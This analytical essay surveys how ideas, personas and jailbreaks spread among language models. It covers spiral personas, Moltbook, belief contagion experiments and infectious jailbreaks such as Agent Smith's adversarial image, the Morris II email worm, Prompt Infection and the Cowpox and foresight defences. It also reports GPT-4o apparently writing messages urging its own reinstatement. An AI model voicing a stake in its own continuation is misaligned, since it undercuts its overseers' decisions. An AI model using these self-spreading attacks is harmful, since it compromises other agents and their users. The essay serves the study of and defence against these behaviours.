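Raymond Douglas tried to draw predictions from the parasite analogy, in a piece that Pollak calls compelling. A biological parasite that needs its host for a long time does better if the host stays fairly healthy, while one that spreads quickly can do more damage and still survive, so different routes of transmission favour different parasites. Douglas treats the underlying pattern of information as the parasite and the persona as its symptom, so a persona can be sincerely friendly while the pattern still spreads in ways that harm people.

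His most testable prediction was that distinct strains would emerge, each adapted to its own route and audience. If the personas still looked uniform in late 2026, that would count against strong selection. Pollak's survey of commercial apps shows some variety, but it came from people designing products for a market and advertising them to existing audiences, not from selection among copied prompts. Robert Edward Grant, an entrepreneur, announced a mystical chatbot called The Architect to about 700,000 Instagram followers in early 2025. It began as a free custom version of ChatGPT, moved to Grant's own messaging platform and is now a premium feature of a streaming service. Other apps offer conversations with the user's "higher self" or with an imitation of a famous guru.

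Douglas also expected useful behaviour, such as seeking continuity and posting seeds, to last longer than arbitrary decoration such as spirals and alchemical symbols. So far the decoration has lasted too. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes communities converging on images of mirrors, portals and above all the spiral, more than a year after the first wave. Douglas allowed that spirals might help the personas to spread, but this makes the analogy compatible with either outcome and so of little use for prediction.

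He also predicted that attempts to suppress the personas would select for better-hidden ones within months. The coded messages that Lopez found are suggestive, but they appeared before any known suppression campaign, so they can't be a response to one. Finally, he predicted that cases would be either very mild or very harmful, with few in between. Testing this would require counting the mild cases, but people with a quiet, pleasant chatbot companion have little reason to post about it.

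There may have been too little time for selection to have an effect. The analogy might be more useful with a larger population and more rounds of copying, but for now it mainly provides terms for describing the cases.

### After GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5, and brought it back within days after protests. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" said that GPT-4o itself had clearly written many of the messages asking for its return. OpenAI (2026) says that some paying users wanted more time to adapt and preferred the model's warmth. By January 2026 only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and on 13 February OpenAI permanently withdrew it from ChatGPT.

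Lopez saw persona activity fall markedly from August 2025. When she checked her original accounts again that December, about half had stopped posting about spirals. TechRepublic, citing The Verge, reports that posts then dropped sharply after GPT-4o's withdrawal in February. Removing GPT-4o would have made little difference if seeds had been enough to keep the personas growing on other models. Both declines therefore suggest that *R* is below 1 on the remaining models, and that the wave had depended on GPT-4o to keep starting new cases.

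Other factors complicate this test. GPT-4o returned within days in August, although users now had to select it and many suspected that OpenAI had weakened it. Press coverage was also growing, and moderators of ordinary Reddit forums were removing the posts. Any group of accounts devoted to an obsession loses some members over four months, and nobody compared this group with a similar one, such as people newly interested in astrology.

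Even so, the other half were still posting four months after GPT-4o stopped being the default, much longer than the minutes or single sessions covered by most experiments on what people learn from chatbots. TechRepublic's August 2026 article again reports that about half of the accounts were active, but this may repeat the December count, so it is weak evidence about what happened after February. The article also reports that newer models can still produce such personas under some conditions.

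As the final withdrawal of GPT-4o approached, some users tried to preserve its character by making their own substitutes (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). A spore serves a similar purpose for a single persona, and someone who runs it on an openly available model no longer depends on a company to keep that model online.

The personas could also last through training data. Many of the manifestos were explicitly meant for the next generation of models, and Lopez has urged developers to filter them out. Even a small amount of such material may have an effect. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* cites an eye condition that academics invented in 2024 and described in two obviously bogus papers. Chatbots later presented the condition to users as a real disorder. It is not known whether the manifestos have had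 a comparable effect. A new model that talks about spirals would not be proof, because Gemma 3 4B could do so without having seen the manifestos. A developer could test for an effect by training two otherwise identical models, one with the spiral posts and one without.

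## Stories and beliefs in groups of language models

The spiral personas spread only when people carried them from one chat to another. Researchers can also pass one model's output directly to another model. This lets them choose which model reads what, record all the text passed between models, and rerun the same chain as often as they like.

### Fifty retellings

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) started with 20 human-written texts. A model rewrote one of them, a fresh copy of the same model rewrote the result, and so on for 50 steps. The instruction was either to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, or to continue it. They tested six models and ran each combination of text, instruction and model five times, producing 1,800 chains. After every step, software scored the text's toxicity from 0 to 1, its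 positivity from −1 to 1, its difficulty (roughly the years of schooling a reader needs) and its length.

If a chain has an attractor, texts that start far apart should end up close together. To estimate where, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its initial one:

$$x_{50} = a + s\,x_0.$$

They then treated the final text as the start of another 50 steps. After *m* such rounds, the predicted score is

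$$x_{50m} = l + s^m (x_0 - l), \qquad l = \frac{a}{1-s}.$$

When *s* is between −1 and 1, the second term shrinks and the score approaches *l*, the attractor's position. For a slope between 0 and 1, the attractor's strength is 1 − *s*. Suppose the line for positivity has *a* = 0.4 and *s* = 0.2. The attractor is then at 0.5, with a strength of 0.8. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 should reach 0.3 after 50 steps and 0.46 after 100.

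Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor by this definition. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to nearly zero. Freer instructions led to stronger attraction, which was strongest for "continue", weaker for "take inspiration" and weakest for "rephrase". Texts tended to get shorter with GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B but longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B. Fine-tuning also moved some attractors, and the chat versions of two models drifted towards shorter and more difficult texts than the base versions did.

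Results after one retelling often predicted later results poorly. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step, but by the ninth step Llama3-8B's were much less toxic. Comparing single answers would therefore have led a developer to pick the more toxic model for a long chain.

The strength measure shows how little a chain's endpoint depends on its starting point, but not how tightly the endpoints cluster, so a model that ignored its input and wrote something random each time would get a perfect score of 1. For the two Llama models, the positivity scores split into two groups. A single straight line can give only one position, which may lie between the groups, where few texts end up.

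Later work has added human readers. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read either original texts or versions that had gone through 100 AI retellings. Readers found the retold versions more polished and credible, even though these contained less factual information, fewer perspectives and less emotion. If people pass on what sounds credible, the retold versions could spread more readily despite these losses, but the experiment did not test whether people shared them.

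Because instructions have such a large effect, it is hard to tell how much of the drift comes from the model itself. To check, *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reran an earlier telephone game with GPT-3.5 under three sets of instructions, one of which only asked for the message to be relayed, without mentioning accuracy. Each chain had 15 agents. The analysis treated each chain, rather than each message, as the independent unit because every message depends on the one before it.

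### Claude talking to Claude

Two copies of a model that talk freely can drift just as far. Anthropic reported the best-known case in its 2025 system card for Claude 4, a safety report released with the model. Its researchers connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In at least 90% of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emojis or blank messages that stood for silence. In a sample of 200 transcripts, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per transcript. Only 16.5% contained a spiral emoji, but one contained 2,725.

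Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not intentionally trained Claude to behave this way. The same behavior appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, including some in which Claude had a harmful task. When the copies could end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before it turned mystical. So the blissful ending probably occurs only when the set-up keeps two agents talking after they have run out of things to say.

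Later Claude models ended their conversations differently. For Claude Mythos Preview's 2026 system card, Anthropic ran 200 such conversations with each of several models.

| Model | Ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emojis | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emojis | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

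Anthropic found no blissful endings in any model from the 4.5 generation onwards. But Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, found them in DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't reach them. The disagreement about Sonnet 4.5 may come from different definitions. Anthropic counted long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emojis. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had a model sort stretches of conversation into six phases and counted the last two, one of which covers any "spiritual/meditative convergence". The two studies also used different opening prompts.

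This kind of drift isn't necessarily harmful. Lopez-Sola and colleagues placed finished conversations before dangerous scientific requests, and most of the models then responded safely more often, especially after blissful conversations. However, the blissful conversations came almost entirely from the four models above, so comparing them with other conversations largely means comparing different models. A conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek safer, which suggests that the mysticism may have contributed little to the improvement.

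Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, mention that this may happen because each copy responds with slightly more enthusiasm than its partner showed, and the small increases add up. Two copies of one model share the same bias, so neither reduces the other's enthusiasm.

Ko and Geiping also tested pairs of different models. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics and converted each response into a point in a 384-dimensional space, where similar texts lie close together. When a model debated itself, its responses ended up in a region characteristic of that model, and this also happened in repeated runs and without assigned sides. In mixed pairs, the models' responses moved towards each other's regions. Claude Haiku influenced its partners more than they influenced it, and they picked up habits such as commenting on the conversation itself,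 while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

One of their measures is weaker than it looks. It takes the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of its nearest neighbour, and divides this by the spread of the model's own endpoints. Ko and Geiping read a score above 1 as a sign of separation, and all eight models they scored were above it, at 1.50 to 4.08. But for any two models A and B, that average squared distance is always

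$$d^2 = W_A + W_B + \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2,$$

where *W* is the spread of a model's endpoints and *μ* is their centre. Dividing by *W*ₐ therefore can't give less than 1, and two models with identical endpoints would score 2. The repeated runs and the mixed pairs are better evidence.

If the pull really is unequal, a transmission probability measured between copies of one model may not hold when that model talks to a different one. A tester would need to measure each pair of models separately, in both directions.

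### How many peers it takes

The telephone game can't measure adoption, because the instructions force every agent to pass the text on. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) gave their agents a choice. They told a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to act as a reasonable person who considers what peers think. They then showed it a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston, told it how many of its ten peers had accepted the forecast, and required it to reply ADOPT or DECLINE.

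The researchers didn't need to sample lots of answers. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and they calculated the probability of adoption from the scores of the two replies:

$$p_{\text{adopt}}(k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell_A - \ell_D)}},$$

where *k* is the number of peers who have accepted the claim, *ℓ*ₐ is the score for ADOPT and *ℓ*_D the score for DECLINE.

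This probability follows an S-shaped curve as *k* increases. The first few peers add little, the next few add a lot, and the last few add little. In a simple contagion, the first peer adds the most. Suppose four peers give an agent a 50% chance of adopting. In a simple contagion, one peer would then give a 16% chance and six would give 65%. On an S-shaped curve where each peer adds one point to the difference in scores, one peer would give 5% and six would give 88%.

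Banerjee and Moghaddas interpret the S-shaped curve as a sign of complex contagion, in which adoption usually requires several sources. The shape alone is weak evidence, because the formula turns any steady rise in the difference between the scores into an S. The steep part often comes only after several peers, which is stronger evidence. But the agents read one sentence containing a number, and nobody knows whether they would react the same way to several separate messages. In an experiment with simulated social feeds, Usman and Williamson found no reliable advantage to spreading the same amount of exposure over several sources (*Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, 2026).

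The threshold is the number of peers at which the probability of acceptance reaches 50%. For a plausible temperature, it was 3 expert peers or 9.4 unreliable ones, and it was higher for less plausible temperatures. An agent that expected a heatwave or a cold snap needed many more peers before it accepted a forecast of 22°C. The agent's described character had the largest range of effects, since credulous agents accepted even implausible claims from one peer and hardened sceptics never accepted anything.

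These influences mostly added up. Across 27 combinations of claim, source and character, adding the three effects together explained 92% of the variation in thresholds, and 80% with a second language model, Mistral-7B. Banerjee and Moghaddas suggest that all three change one underlying quantity: how well a claim fits with what the agent already believes. That is plausible, but they summarised each combination with a single number, so the result doesn't show that the model computes a single quantity internally. A few words in a prompt can move an agent from believing nearly everything to believing nothing, so a threshold describes a model together with its instructions.

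The researchers then put 30 of these agents on a network, made some of them believers in a claim, and let the rest decide at each step whether to believe it, based on the share of their neighbours who did. When the claim was of middling plausibility, nearly all the agents adopted it in some runs and few did in others, even under identical conditions. This looks like Music Lab, where the same song did well in one world and poorly in another.

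Clustering helped, as the theory of complex contagion predicts. The table shows the average share of agents who ended up believing.

| Model and claim | Clustered network | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, temperature | 67% | 43% |
| Mistral, temperature | 83% | 65% |
| Qwen, commuting time | 62% | 48% |

Banerjee and Moghaddas ran these comparisons close to the tipping point, where the network can make the most difference. Their agents also met the condition Wan and colleagues had identified, since they almost never adopted without reinforcement and almost always did with enough of it. With more credulous agents, the advantage might well disappear.

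### Beliefs that outlast their promoters

An agent that already holds a belief may need less support to keep it than it needed to adopt it. Banerjee and Moghaddas therefore measured a second curve, the probability that a believer keeps the belief when *k* of ten peers share it. They then added "zealots", agents that never give up the belief, until every agent held it, and gradually removed them again. Every remaining agent still held the belief after the last zealot was gone.

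Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its history as well as on current conditions. Suppose that agents adopt a belief when at least seven of their ten neighbours hold it, and drop it only when fewer than two do. Without outside pressure, a group then stays as it began, whether everyone in it holds the belief or no one does.

Banerjee and Moghaddas measured the effect as the area between the adoption curves on the way up and on the way down. For Qwen, the area was 0.067 for plausible temperatures, 0.096 for borderline ones and 0.252 for implausible ones. Implausible claims needed the most pressure to start spreading, but agents held on to them firmly once their neighbours agreed. For Mistral, the area was zero for plausible claims, because agents accepted them so easily that the belief took over almost immediately on the way up.

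The paper concludes that a false consensus may be hard to correct, but its experiment didn't test whether agents would ignore a correction. The researchers withdrew the claim's promoters, but nobody argued against the claim, offered a rival forecast or waited to see what the temperature turned out to be. The experiment does show that a belief can survive without its original backers, so a developer who removes the agent that started a bad idea may not have done enough to stop it. The models were also small and several years behind the best ones available in 2026.

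### Making a simulated person more extreme

Those agents saw only how many peers agreed. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) had one agent, the influencer, argue with another, the target, for 30 turns. The influencer tried to make one of the target's beliefs more extreme. Both agents ran on Llama-3.1-8B, and the target played one of 3,309 people whose details came from the General Social Survey, a large survey of Americans.

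In the "resonance" condition, the belief was one the target already considered important, such as the value of satisfying work. In the "persuasion" condition, it was one the target considered unimportant, such as that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. In the control conversations, the influencer discussed the same beliefs neutrally. Every five turns, the target answered questions about the belief's importance, its feelings towards supporters and opponents, the money and time it would give, and its willingness to accept violent protest or go to war. These answers stayed out of the conversation so they couldn't affect it.

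Persuasion raised all six measures compared with its control, although support for violent protest rose only slightly and only after about ten turns. To compare the two conditions, Seckin and colleagues calculated

$$\Delta = (R_U - R_C) - (P_U - P_C),$$

where *R* is a score under resonance, *P* the score under persuasion, *U* marks the radicalising conversation and *C* its control. If resonance raised a score by 2 points over its control and persuasion raised it by 0.5, Δ would be 1.5. It was positive for all six measures and generally grew during the conversation. The gap was there from the start, which the authors attribute to the target's existing preference for the important belief. But the target had that preference in the control conversation as well, so it should cancel out and can't explain the gap by itself.

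The influencer also used seven tactics, including flattery, emotional support and unverified claims. All worked better than neutral discussion, but none was best on every measure. Criticising opponents produced the strongest commitment of time and the most acceptance of violence, but surprisingly it did less than other tactics to widen the gap between the target's feelings towards supporters and towards opponents.

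Seckin and colleagues also found that radicalising an important belief affected a related one, while an unimportant belief barely changed. They see this as evidence that the model's beliefs form a connected structure and that the target wasn't just giving higher numbers to everything. They seem right about the numbers, but the claim about structure is shakier because some of the related beliefs were close to restatements. One pair was the claim that satisfying jobs make a big difference to well-being and the claim that meaningful work is essential for mental health and happiness.

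It is also hard to interpret a model's growing willingness to go to war over a belief it didn't care about at first. The target may have been playing a person who was getting carried away, and the researchers didn't test whether it would act differently in a real task. The target never talked to a third agent, so the study measures adoption and intensity but not whether the target would pass the belief on.

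### Would people have resisted?

Hitz, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, compared how models and people made the same choices. The Russian newspaper Век's article *Как ИИ-агенты могут влиять на распространение идей в социальных сетях* (2026) describes the design and says *npj Complexity* published the work on 6 November 2026. In one task, participants assessed energy policies and saw what share of other people supported them. In the other, they decided whether to switch to a messaging app that some of their acquaintances used. The human answers came from two earlier experiments, with usable data from 277 and 284 participants.

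Five language models did the same tasks, and they generally copied other people's choices after fewer examples than humans needed. The researchers then used these thresholds in 155,520 simulations on 18 real friendship networks of American teenagers, varying the share of AI agents. Adoption spread further as that share rose, and even a fairly small share raised it above the level of an all-human network.

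A low threshold matters because each early adopter counts as a peer for everyone else. Suppose a person will switch apps once three friends have, and only two have so far. If another friend is an AI agent that needs just two examples, the agent switches and becomes the third, so the person switches too.

The simulation assumes that people give an agent's choice the same weight as a friend's. That may be wrong when people know which accounts are AI, since Glickman and Sharot found that the label on an answer changed how much people learned from it. The simulation's results agree with the rerun of Music Lab, in which agents followed the crowd more than people had. But the most capable models in that rerun came close to human behaviour, so the difference may shrink with newer models.

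Following others can also help a group of agents agree without a leader. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied this in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* by having agents in groups of different sizes choose between two opinions. Whether this agreement is useful or dangerous depends on what the group agrees on.

### Crustafarianism and Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, appeared in late January 2026. It resembles Reddit, but people can't post on it directly and have to act through AI assistants such as OpenClaw. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht built it with his own agent. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that five days after he started, the site had a claimed 1.5 million agents as users, and they had made about 124,000 posts.

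Other counts are much lower. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) counts just over 27,000 agents on 5 February, with 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. That is about five posts per agent, while the claimed figures work out to one post for every 12 agents. Most of the claimed users had presumably never posted anything. Any estimate of how many agents were exposed to an idea, and so of how catchy it was, would depend heavily on which count is right.

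The best-known idea on Moltbook was Crustafarianism, a mock religion about lobsters. ForkLog quotes the owner of the agent that started it, who reported giving the agent access to the site and going to sleep. The agent then designed the faith, wrote its theology and built a website, and by morning there were 43 "prophets". The religion had a church with scriptures and dogmas within a day of the site's launch.

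The count of 43 prophets fits very different patterns of spread, so it can't be read as a reproduction number of 43. If the founding agent recruited all 43 itself, the cascade was a pure broadcast, with a structural virality of about 1.95. If each prophet recruited the next, it was a chain, with a structural virality of 15. Becoming a prophet may also have meant no more than signing up for a title, and an agent that did so and never mentioned lobsters again would not really be a host of the idea.

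The lobster theme may not have needed to spread much between agents either. Agents running on OpenClaw already had a claw in the name of their software, and they were posting on a site named after moulting, so many of them could have thought of lobster jokes independently. Similarly, users of GPT-4o seem to have arrived at spirals without copying one another.

It is also unclear how much of this was the owners' doing. An owner writes an agent's instructions and can tell it what to post, so a reader can't tell from a post alone whether the agent came up with it, followed a vague suggestion or published what its owner dictated. The founder described an agent working alone overnight, but this is one person's report of a story that was attracting a lot of attention. The 43 prophets also had owners, some of whom may have found the religion funny and sent their agents to join.

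Studies of the whole site suggest that the agents socialised less than the screenshots implied. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) found that within twelve days attention was extremely concentrated and mostly one-way. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) found little sustained back-and-forth between pairs of agents. Positive emotion appeared mainly in greetings and introductions, and technical coordination shaped the network more than conversation did.

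Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* proposed judging ideas from the site by whether they have effects elsewhere, a stricter test than popularity. Many agents had posted about the supposed horror of losing their memories, and some suggested technical fixes. If agents built the software for these fixes and owners added it to their own agents, the idea would have spread beyond Moltbook and changed how agents work. Similarly, a religion would be more significant if its followers stopped using their tools one day a week.

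### From the laboratory to the live network

Measures that researchers can calculate from the text alone carry over most easily between settings. Toxicity, length and similarity can be calculated in the same way for a Moltbook post as for the fiftieth retelling of a story. Usman and Williamson studied a setting between these two, in which agents saw a feed of other agents' posts, ranked by the agents' own likes. Over 112 sets of trials, the wording of the final posts was more alike than when agents saw only the topic. The increase was statistically clear but tiny, at about 0.008 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1 for the four main models and 0.011 for three larger ones. The agents' opinions didn't generally converge along with their wording, so a tester who took shared vocabulary as a sign of shared beliefs would have been misled. The comparison also can't separate the effect of ranking the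 posts from the effect of seeing them.

The position of an attractor is harder to generalize to Moltbook. Perez and colleagues mainly used chains of identical models with one fixed instruction, whereas agents on Moltbook can run on different models and have different owners. Ko and Geiping's experiments with pairs of different models suggest that a mixed population would drift towards the behaviour of its more influential models, but they tested only two agents at a time.

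Banerjee and Moghaddas used rings and random networks of 30 agents, in which everyone had a similar number of neighbours. On a site like Moltbook, where a few agents get most of the attention, an idea can spread at a much lower average transmission probability, provided that the popular agents adopt it. Clustering may matter less there. Hysteresis may also be weaker, because it depends on believers repeatedly seeing that their neighbours still agree, and few pairs of agents on Moltbook kept talking. Researchers could test both possibilities by measuring the same adoption curves in the laboratory, using Moltbook's real network structure.

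The numerical values of adoption thresholds and the transmission probability don't carry over, because they change with the prompt, the claim and the partner. Estimating them requires knowing what each agent read before it decided. Moltbook's public posts show which agents wrote about lobsters but not which ones read about them without writing about them, the same gap Lopez faced with seeds on Reddit. The site's operator could fill this gap by logging what agents read and showing a harmless new phrase to a random half of them.

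## Infectious jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model break its rules, for example by answering a request that its developer trained it to refuse. An infectious jailbreak also spreads from one agent to others, so an attacker who compromises one agent can reach many more without further effort. Researchers know where the input started and can search every agent's memory for copies, unlike with the lobster religion on Moltbook.

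### One altered image

Research on infectious jailbreaks began with *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). Its simulated agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that can interpret images. Each agent had a personality, a record of its last three exchanges and an album of up to ten images.

In every round, the researchers randomly divided the agents into questioners and answerers and paired them. The questioner wrote a short plan, and search software picked the image in the questioner's album that best matched the plan. The questioner sent this image to the answerer with a question about it. After the answerer replied, the software saved the image in the answerer's album and deleted the oldest image if the album was full.

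The researchers altered one image in ways people would hardly notice, so that the search software tended to pick it whatever the plan was and the model tended to respond to it with a particular harmful sentence. An agent that held the image therefore sent it to nearly every agent it questioned, which then held it too.

In groups of 256 agents that started with one copy, about 89% of the agents had produced the harmful sentence by round 16, and nearly all had by round 24. An attacker who jailbroke one agent per round by hand could reach at most 32 agents in 32 rounds. Gu and colleagues also tried giving agents written instructions to spread the harmful content, but these infected no agents.

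In the largest simulation, with about a million agents, almost all were infected before round 32. The researchers put the image in 1,024 albums to save computing time, although the paper's opening pages attribute this result to altering one agent's album.

### The equation for the infected share

Let *c* be the share of agents that carry the image, *β* the chance that a carrier passes it to an answerer who doesn't have it, and *γ* the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. In a random pair, the questioner has the image and the answerer doesn't with probability *c*(1 − *c*). There is one pair for every two agents, so new infections add *βc*(1 − *c*)/2 to the share each round, while losses subtract *γc*. This gives the paper's equation:

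$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{\beta c(1-c)}{2} - \gamma c.$$

When carriers are rare, 1 − *c* is close to 1 and the right-hand side is about (*β*/2 − *γ*)*c*, so the share grows only if *β* > 2*γ*. This is the usual threshold of *R* = 1. A carrier asks questions in half of the rounds and keeps the image for 1/*γ* rounds on average, so *R* = *β*/(2*γ*).

Growth stops when new infections and losses balance, so that *β*(1 − *c*)/2 = *γ*. Solving for *c* gives the long-run share of carriers:

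$$c^* = 1 - \frac{2\gamma}{\beta}.$$

If *β* is 0.8 and *γ* is 0.1, then *R* is 4 and the share of carriers settles at 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. A defence that halved *β* to 0.4 would still leave 50% of the agents carrying the image. To end the outbreak, it would have to lower *β* to 0.2.

The time an outbreak takes grows with the logarithm of the population. With these rates and one initial carrier, the equation gives about 47 rounds for the image to reach half the agents in a population of one million, and 23 more in a population of one billion. The shortcut with 1,024 albums therefore probably saved the researchers about 14 rounds without changing the outcome. But the equation describes averages, and a single first carrier could lose the image before passing it on.

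The size of the album affects both rates. In an album with room for only two images, newer images soon replace the harmful one, which raises *γ*. In one set of tests, 54% of agents with such albums produced the harmful sentence in round 16, compared with 88% of agents with room for six images. With room for ten, the figure fell to 78%, probably because the search software had more harmless images to choose from.

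An agent can carry the image without producing the harmful sentence. Gu and colleagues use a third rate, *α*, for the chance that a carrier produces that sentence in a given round, so the share of agents misbehaving is *αc*. In some tests with fainter alterations, the image kept spreading quickly while *α* fell, often because agents said something close to the target sentence but not identical. Someone who counted only harmful outputs would have thought the outbreak was over while the image was still in many albums.

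### What does the copying

In *Agent Smith*, the album software copies the image regardless of the model's response, so training the model to refuse harmful requests would mainly lower *α* and do little to *β*. The copy is also faithful, so the image can pass through many agents without degrading as a retold story does.

Text attacks rely more on the model. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built an email worm called Morris II. It targets assistants that store incoming messages and look up relevant ones when drafting an email. When an assistant retrieves the harmful message, the model reproduces it in the new email.

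*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) summarises the results of the updated version, which used 2,000 emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one set-up, about one in five of the messages that an infected assistant wrote compromised another assistant. At that rate, an infected assistant that wrote more than five messages to uninfected assistants would infect more than one of them on average. After 20 steps from assistant to assistant, the attack still worked nearly every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 64% of the time with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is a loss of about 2% per step.

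In *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024), an agent reads a document that contains harmful text, and the model itself copies the text into the agent's message to the next agent. When each agent saw only the previous agent's message, self-copying attacks got past the second agent, but other attacks rarely did.

Lee and Tiwari also let groups of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents talk in random pairs. The text reached everyone after 4.7 turns on average in groups of 10 and about 10.7 turns in groups of 50. Lee and Tiwari conclude that spread becomes more efficient in larger groups, because it takes fewer turns per agent. But this would happen with any exponential growth, so it isn't evidence that larger groups are more vulnerable in some other way.

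These agents brought only three memories into each conversation, chosen partly by how important a model had rated them. A version of the text that caused the model to rate it as important spread to every agent. Without that feature, the text stopped spreading after three turns because other memories displaced it. The ranking of memories thus affected the infection's spread, as the size of the album did in *Agent Smith*.

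| Study | What brings the input back | What makes the new copy |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Image search | Album software |
| Cohen and colleagues | Search of stored emails | The model, when it writes an email |
| Lee and Tiwari | Incoming messages and ranked memories | The model, in its reply |

Infectious jailbreaks can spread without any agent finding the content convincing, unlike ideas that spread by persuasion. But when the model does the copying, its abilities affect the spread. In Lee and Tiwari's tests, GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 at recognising and ignoring the attack, but when the attack succeeded, GPT-4o copied the text more accurately and carried out the harmful task more reliably. A more capable model could therefore have a higher or lower *β*, depending on which of these abilities improved more.

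### Spreading a cure

The threshold gives defenders the target of keeping *β* at or below 2*γ*. Because the probability *β* can't exceed 1, a defence that cleared the image from half of the carriers in every round would end any such outbreak, however well the attacker had designed the image. Gu and colleagues pointed out this target but left the design of a practical defence to others.

*Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes countering the harmful image with another image. The defender controls a few agents, which check their own conversations for harmful content. When one of them finds some, it makes a "cure", an image that the search software ranks above the harmful one but that leads to normal answers. The cure then spreads through the same random chats. In the paper's analysis, it prevails over the harmful image if a cured questioner is more likely to convert an infected answerer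 than the other way round.

In the experiments, the defender controlled 4 of 128 agents. At round 50 of the simulation, at least 94% of agents were still infected without the defence, compared with at most about 3% with it.

But the cure came too late for most agents. Between 84% and 92% had been infected at some point by round 32, and at the peak 55% to 78% were infected at once. Curing an agent afterwards doesn't help much if a single act, such as deleting a file, does the damage. More defenders shortened the outbreak, and with 16 of them the peak fell to about 40%.

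An attacker can also respond to the cure. Wu and colleagues tested this by releasing a second harmful image built from the cure, and the second wave was much smaller than the first. They argue that every harmful image has some cure, because the cure only has to rank first in the search, while the attacker's image must also cause harm. The argument is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that a defender will find the cure quickly.

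### Cleaning each agent separately

Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026) object in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* that a shared cure makes agents alike. An agent with the cure in its album keeps choosing that image, much as an infected agent keeps choosing the harmful one, so the whole group ends up discussing the same thing. Wu and colleagues had acknowledged that their cure could make conversations monotonous.

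Ma and colleagues measured this with entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i P_i \log P_i,$$

where *P*ᵢ is the share of searches that return image *i*. If a group uses ten images equally often, *H* is about 2.30. If half of all searches return the cure and the other nine images share the rest equally, *H* falls to 1.79, or 78% of the original diversity. If every search returns the cure, *H* is zero.

Their alternative is a foresight-guided defence. Before an agent talks to anyone, it rehearses conversations as several invented characters, who would normally pick different images and say different things. If they all pick the same image and give similar answers, the agent probably carries a harmful image. If its behaviour has just changed, it deletes the newest image. Otherwise, it repeatedly splits the album in half and tests each part until it has narrowed down where the harmful image is.

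The table shows some of the results for groups of 128 agents, four of which started with the harmful image.

| Model and defence | Ever infected | Peak infected at once | Diversity compared with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, none | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| LLaVA-1.5, Cowpox | 95% | 41% | 73% |
| LLaVA-1.5, foresight | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL, none | 100% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen2-VL, Cowpox | 100% | 83% | 67% |
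| Qwen2-VL, foresight | 0% | 0% | 96% |

The zeros are possible because the agents clean their albums before the first conversation. Across all the attacks on LLaVA-1.5, at most 5.47% of agents were ever infected. In separate tests, the rehearsals detected between 88% and 100% of carriers, and the cleaning removed 97.7% of the harmful images. Multiplying 88% by 97.7% gives a *γ* of about 0.86, above the 0.5 that is enough to stop any image.

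The defence roughly doubled the running time, wrongly flagged 6% to 7% of healthy agents, and deleted about a fifth of the harmless images in the cleaning test. On a third model, InternVL2, diversity fell to 81%. The infection figures for InternVL2 without this defence are identical to two decimal places to those for a fourth model, InstructBLIP, so at least one set is probably a mistake.

The criticism of Cowpox is fair, but it is less clear how much the lost diversity matters. Wu and colleagues found that the quality of their agents' answers to ordinary requests recovered once the cure had spread, so a group of agents may be able to work well while repeatedly looking at the same picture. A more serious concern is that whoever controls the few defending agents can show every agent an image of their choice.

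An attacker who knew about the rehearsals might design an image that the search software picks less consistently. That would lower *β* and make the image harder to detect, but it could still spread as long as *β* stayed above 2*γ*.

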